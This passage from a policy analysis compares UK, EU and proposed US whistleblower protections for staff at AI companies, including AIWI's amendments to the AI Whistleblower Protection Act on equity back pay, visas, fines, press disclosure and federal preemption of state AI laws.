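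She could report through the company's official channel, to the AI Office, or to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, whose office can help her work out beforehand whether her report qualifies. In 2025, Koivula and Koch noted that Ireland had not yet designated a specialist recipient for AI. She also has a better argument than most for going straight to the press, since an epidemic would be irreversible. That would still be risky, because member states have implemented that part of the Directive differently.

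### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and did not adopt it. AIWI has not finished its map of the three jurisdictions, so British staff have to rely on the statute and on other organisations' guides.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that disclosing the information is in the public interest, and that the information tends to show one of these:

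- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

A report in the danger category does not have to involve a breach of law. The statute also covers breaches of foreign law, so a worker in London can report that her company has violated the EU's AI Act.

The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025 extended the list by making sexual harassment a category of its own. According to CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, the change took effect on 6 April 2026. It does not affect reports about dangerous models.

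The Act covers employees, agency workers and some contractors. Whistleblowing International Network's *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing*, written with the charity Protect and The Signals Network, warns that volunteers, non-executive directors, job applicants and the genuinely self-employed may have no protection. The guide also advises workers to give facts, because a bare allegation may not qualify for protection. For example, a description of the model's response to a tester is a stronger report than "The model is unsafe." Tone also matters, because British courts have accepted some dismissals over the way a worker raised a concern.

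Any further conditions depend on whom the worker tells. There are none if she tells her employer. If she tells a prescribed person, meaning a regulator or official whom the government has listed for a particular subject, she must reasonably believe that her report falls within that person's remit and that what she says is substantially true.

For the press or anyone else, she must again believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. One of the following must also apply:

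- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to it or to a prescribed person
- no prescribed person covers the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence
- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing

The Act waives this last requirement if the matter is "exceptionally serious". The law firm CMS's guide, *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in the United Kingdom*, says that the law protects reports to the media only in exceptional situations. But British law is more flexible than the Directive in that it can protect a private disclosure to an outside safety organisation if it meets these conditions.

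The Act voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, but only to that extent, so a nondisclosure agreement still applies to a chat with a friend. The Act does not protect someone who commits a crime by disclosing information, such as an official secret. It protects the disclosure but not how the worker got the evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the Act did not protect a teacher disciplined for breaking into the school's computer system to show that it was insecure.

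### Does "likely" danger include a small chance of catastrophe?

The statute covers health or safety that "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penrose* (2003), a case about a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. That seems to rule out protection for someone who thinks a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a pandemic. The tech workers' guide seems to support this strict reading, because it says workers must reasonably believe that harm is likely.

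But the statutory test is whether danger, not injury, is likely. A builder on loose scaffolding is in danger even if it will probably hold. On this reading, a model that already gives strangers usable instructions for making a pathogen endangers people now, however small the chance that one of them succeeds. This reading fits the statute's wording better, though a tribunal could still decide that a remote risk is not a danger. The worker would therefore do better to describe what the model does today than to rely on a forecast.

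### Who can receive a report about frontier AI?

In July 2025, the UK government published a review of the whistleblowing system by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. According to National Law Review's *A Good Start* (2025), the reviewers found that the technology sector had no prescribed person. Three bodies, responsible for tax, health care and pensions, received 96% of the disclosures made to prescribed persons.

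Existing regulators cover parts of what AI companies do. The Information Commissioner, for example, handles misuse of personal data. The Health and Safety Executive covers some dangers to the public from people's work, and a tester could argue that a hazardous model is one of them. However, the Executive mainly deals with places like factories and building sites, and a tribunal might not accept that the tester reasonably thought a software release fell within its remit. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects that another prescribed person covers. A report to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would have to meet the stricter conditions for other recipients unless ministers have added the Institute to the list.

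The reviewers recommended creating prescribed persons for the sectors that lack them, and perhaps one central body for all reports. In November 2025, a bill to set up an Office of the Whistleblower was awaiting its second reading in the House of Commons, scheduled for May 2026. Any new recipient of reports would also need the power and the will to act on them. The reviewers found that regulators treat reports as general information and choose which to investigate, which disappoints many whistleblowers.

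### The tester in London

Under an English contract, the tester's safest first step is to report the danger to a senior manager in writing. She does not need to identify a law that has been broken. It also does not matter whether she works on safety or on product features, though that could decide her case in California. If the model is on sale in the EU, she can add that the release violates Article 55.

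Taking the matter further is harder for her. The AI Office would accept her report, but English law does not treat the office as a prescribed person, so she would have to meet the same conditions as if she had gone to a newspaper. Having told her manager first would satisfy one of them. She would still have to convince a tribunal that her choice of recipient was reasonable, which is easier to do for an expert regulator that keeps information confidential than for a journalist.

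If the company dismisses her, she can claim unfair dismissal from her first day in the job. Compensation is uncapped, which matters when half her pay is equity. But the report must be the only or principal reason for the dismissal, which is harder to prove than a contributing factor. For lesser harm, such as demotion, the courts require only that the report materially influenced the employer.

A whistleblower's chance of winning at an employment tribunal is uncertain. The 2025 review put the success rate at 38%, close to the 42% average for other claims, but other studies it cites found rates between 3% and 21%. Whistleblowers told the reviewers that the process was expensive, and many settle on terms that include a nondisclosure clause.

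## How the gaps shaped proposals for the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give staff across the United States the right to report a danger from AI when nobody has broken a law, a right that only a few states now offer. Six senators, three from each party, led by the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025. AIWI wants Congress to pass it, and in July 2026 published a list of amendments with CARMA, the think tank that Abra Ganz works with.

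### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports about an "AI violation", which means either of two things:

- a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill would also protect reports about an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. An engineer who warned that outsiders could copy a model's weights would not have to show that anyone might die as a result.

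The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, at any employer and in any role. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress. They would only need to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of the bill's definitions. The product engineer in California who found the pathogen result by accident would have the same protection as the tester who was looking for it.

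A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill takes its procedure, including the contributing-factor test, from an aviation safety law that gives workers only 90 days to complain to the department. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), AIWI's analysis of the bill, lists a limit of six years, but that limit applies to the later lawsuit. A worker who relied on it could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

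Under the bill, a whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

Bullock and Arnold of LawAI reviewed the bill favourably in 2025. They think it places very little burden on companies, which would only have to refrain from retaliating. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a law firm's briefing for employers, predicts that companies would face more complaints about supposedly biased algorithms, have more messages to preserve and need new nondisclosure agreements. The firm also warns that the bill could reach every employer that uses AI tools. The bill's text supports that warning, because a supermarket whose hiring software broke federal discrimination law would commit an "AI violation".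 The bill excludes only common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still listed it there in July 2026, and the bill does not appear to have moved since. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill.

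In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. But submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote, and senators submitted more than 200 to the defence bill that same day (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered this one to lie on the table, so a senator would still have to call it up for debate.

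### "Failure to appropriately respond"

AIWI's first amendment would delete these words, so that the bill protected any report of a substantial and specific danger, the standard that has covered federal employees for three decades. Gitau and colleagues argue that the deleted words are new to federal whistleblower law and would take courts years to interpret. Meanwhile, an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and claim that the whistleblower had no protection.

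The phrase also creates a timing problem. Suppose the tester tells her manager about the pathogen on Monday and the company dismisses her on Tuesday. The company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond, and that she had therefore reported a danger but no failure. She would need only a reasonable belief in both the danger and the failure, so Gitau and colleagues go too far when they say she would have to establish both. But she would still need good grounds for two beliefs instead of one.

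AIWI has the better argument, because protecting an unnecessary warning does a company little harm if the warning goes only to a manager or an official. Still, the phrase has some merit. Safety teams look for dangerous abilities and often find them, so a danger that a company is already fixing is not misconduct.

Even with the phrase, the bill would protect many reports that SB 53 does not. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, imagines an employee who warned early on that chatbots can make users emotionally attached and contribute to psychotic episodes. SB 53 would probably not protect the warning, because the harm comes to one user at a time and does not involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. The federal bill might protect it as a report of a danger to public health. But if the company had already added a warning message for users, the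 employee would need a reasonable basis for thinking that message inadequate.

### State law, outside evaluators and duty speech

The bill covers breaches of federal law, but states have written most of the rules on frontier AI. AIWI would add breaches of state AI laws and let staff report them to state regulators and attorneys general. A section of California's Labor Code already protects employees who report a breach of SB 53, so the change would mainly add double back pay for them. Contractors would gain more, because that section does not cover them. AIWI also wants to protect people who help a colleague make a report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

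AI companies often let independent organisations test a model before release in unpaid partnerships. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so if an evaluator discovered that the company had published only the flattering results, the bill would not stop the company from retaliating against her. AIWI proposes covering anyone, whether an organisation or an individual, who has access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement. It would also let them go straight to court where the Labor Department is the wrong place to complain.

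Defining covered workers broadly has good precedent. Federal law already protects the staff of government contractors and subcontractors, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's contractors. Narrow definitions have left workers unprotected before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary.

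The amendment would still need a suitable remedy. A company would most likely retaliate against an unpaid evaluator by cutting off her access to its next model, and double back pay would give her nothing. A court would have to use the bill's general power to order "any other appropriate remedy". The amendment also would not have helped Tomek Korbak, because it would protect staff of the evaluator METR when they report to the government, but not an OpenAI employee who confides in METR.

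AIWI's amendments do not mention duty speech, although Ganz and Koch treat it as essential in their best-practice guide of the same month and would protect it without requiring a higher standard of proof. The bill protects "any lawful act" of giving information to a supervisor, which seems to include a tester's routine report. But because the bill does not mention duty speech, a company could still argue that the tester was only doing her job and so was not protected. AIWI should have asked for a sentence explicitly covering duty speech, which would settle the matter.

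### Equity and visas

The bill doubles "back pay" but does not specify whether that includes shares. Gitau and colleagues think a whistleblower could probably recover shares she already owned. They are less sure about shares that would have vested later, and cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages.

Their figures for Anthropic show how much depends on the answer. Equity makes up 44% to 57% of the median engineer's pay of about $557,000 a year. For an engineer who is out of work for a year before winning, the sums come out as follows:

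| | Equity is 44% of pay | Equity is 57% of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay lost | $312,000 | $240,000 |
| Equity lost | $245,000 | $317,000 |
| Double back pay without equity | $624,000 | $480,000 |
| Double back pay with equity | $1,114,000 | $1,114,000 |

If back pay excluded equity, the doubled award would roughly equal a single year's pay, and the engineer with more equity would not recover her full loss. AIWI would amend the bill to include "equity or equity-like compensation" in back pay. In this example, that change would be worth between $490,000 and $634,000 to her.

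AIWI's claim that the larger award would also deter companies is less convincing. Gitau and colleagues point out that $600,000 is trivial for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, but $1.1 million would be trivial too. The better reason for the amendment is that it would reassure staff who are deciding whether to speak up.

Foreign staff on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, but the bill could make them wait 180 days before going to court. AIWI proposes treating the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation. Under its proposal, a worker with credible evidence of retaliation could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.

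The two July papers set different tests for this relief. The guide requires reasonable cause to believe that the reported misconduct happened, while the bill analysis requires evidence of retaliation. The second test makes more sense, since a worker can suffer retaliation for an honest report that turns out to be mistaken. AIWI models the provision on the POWER Act, which is useful as a drafting example but is itself only a proposal, so it provides no evidence on whether such a rule works.

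### Agreements, fines and prison

The bill would stop a company from using a nondisclosure agreement to defeat a whistleblower's rights. Bullock and Arnold welcome this, because the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the company would lose. But the company could still ask staff to sign the agreement, and staff who thought it was binding would stay silent. AIWI would therefore ban agreements that staff could reasonably read as forbidding a protected report, much as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. Under such a rule, a company could break the law just by giving its staff such an agreement.

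AIWI would also copy the 90-day presumption of retaliation in California's SB 497. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where timing could matter. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If the bill covered her objections, the presumption would require OpenAI to justify firing her so soon after she raised them, but it would not establish whose account was true.

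Another amendment would let a court reinstate a whistleblower while the case is pending. This would change less than AIWI suggests, because the aviation procedure already allows the Labor Department to order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated.

The largest change would be to add fines, which the bill lacks. AIWI proposes up to $10,000 per violation for individuals and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for organisations. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, about 45 times the double back pay in the example above. Only a penalty on this scale is likely to worry a large AI company.

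AIWI also proposes prison terms for people who knowingly and wilfully retaliate, of up to one year, or up to five if the victim had reported a danger to the public. Since AI safety reports are mostly about danger, the longer sentence would usually be available. AIWI expects few prosecutions but hopes that managers will take fewer risks if they are personally liable. The proposal could lose the bill some support, and the fines would have most of the same effect.

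### Should the law protect going to the press?

AIWI's two July papers give opposite answers, although Ganz and Koch worked on both. The best-practice guide advises American lawmakers not to protect public disclosure, because doing so would be unprecedented in the United States. The bill analysis agrees that it would be unprecedented but recommends it anyway, if the worker meets one of three conditions:

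- she has already reported to her employer or an authority, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time
- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to the public
- she reasonably believes that official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence

Disclosures of classified information would stay unprotected. Gitau and colleagues argue that without the proposed change, staff must either keep using channels that have failed or go public and lose all protection. They add that companies might prefer the change to heavier regulation, since staff could raise the alarm when a risk appeared.

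Both papers exaggerate how new the idea is. The law that protects federal employees can cover disclosures to journalists, unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids them. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was taking marshals off some flights. The federal bill's standard of danger comes from the same law. The precedent is of limited use for AI companies, though, because their secrets are private property and some could help a criminal build a weapon.

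AIWI's conditions are also loose. Respondents to its own survey had so little confidence in government that nearly all could say reporting to an authority seemed futile. The first condition would let someone go to a newspaper after telling only a manager, which EU law normally does not allow. Because a company's test results are not usually classified, the tester could claim protection for publishing the pathogen instructions themselves.

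The guide's advice is better for this bill. Bullock and Arnold think the bill balances whistleblower protection sensibly against trade secrets because it protects only reports to officials and people inside the company. They also saw no substantial opposition from industry in mid-2025, and a clause protecting leaks to the press would lead to some. Congress could later add a narrower right to go to the press, for people who have reported to an authority, waited a fixed period and left out details that would help an attacker.

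### Paying whistleblowers

Neither AIWI paper proposes a reward programme like the SEC's. Beri and Baker (2026) argue for one in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 87% of the whistleblowers apparently had moral motives, and 27% had financial ones. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation; the range reflects cases with unclear records.

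These numbers do not show that rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample also favours famous cases and leaves out people who stayed silent, whose decisions a reward is meant to change. Beri and Baker rely instead on the SEC's record and on a review of experiments that found payment makes people more likely to report. They suggest paying whistleblowers at least the same share of the penalty as the SEC does, and possibly more because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers.

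If a whistleblower's reward is a share of the penalty, she gets nothing when there is no penalty. The tester's company broke no law by releasing the model, so under the current bill she would have protection but no reward, however grave the danger. Rewards would suit reports that a company had lied to a regulator or smuggled chips. A reward program would also need enough staff to read the tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and paid 47 people.

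### What if Congress overrides state AI laws?

In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of a much broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require frontier companies to publish and follow safety plans, and it has its own whistleblower section. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would also override for three years state laws on AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

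The draft Great American AI Act protects employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or regulations on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's SB 53 covers fewer people, but it also protects reports of catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a law. The draft would therefore only partly do what the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it would, which is to turn leading state whistleblower rules into national standards.

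If the override included SB 53's whistleblower rules, the tester in California could lose her right to report the pathogen as a danger. She would have to show that the company had broken a federal duty, for example by ignoring its published safety plan. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive, because the draft exempts laws that apply to every industry, but that state law also requires a breach of law. A tester in New York would be better protected, because that state's general law covers danger to the public.

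The override would also undercut AIWI's amendment on state law, since staff cannot report a breach of a rule that no longer applies. In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), the signatories support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but oppose any deal that trades it for an override of state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call (2026) that the Great American AI Act did not justify overriding state safeguards either.

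If Congress overrides the state laws, the whistleblower bill's protection for reports of danger would matter more, because it does not depend on any other AI law remaining in force. Obernolte is a sponsor of both the whistleblower bill and the draft that would override the state laws, and he could add that protection to his draft.
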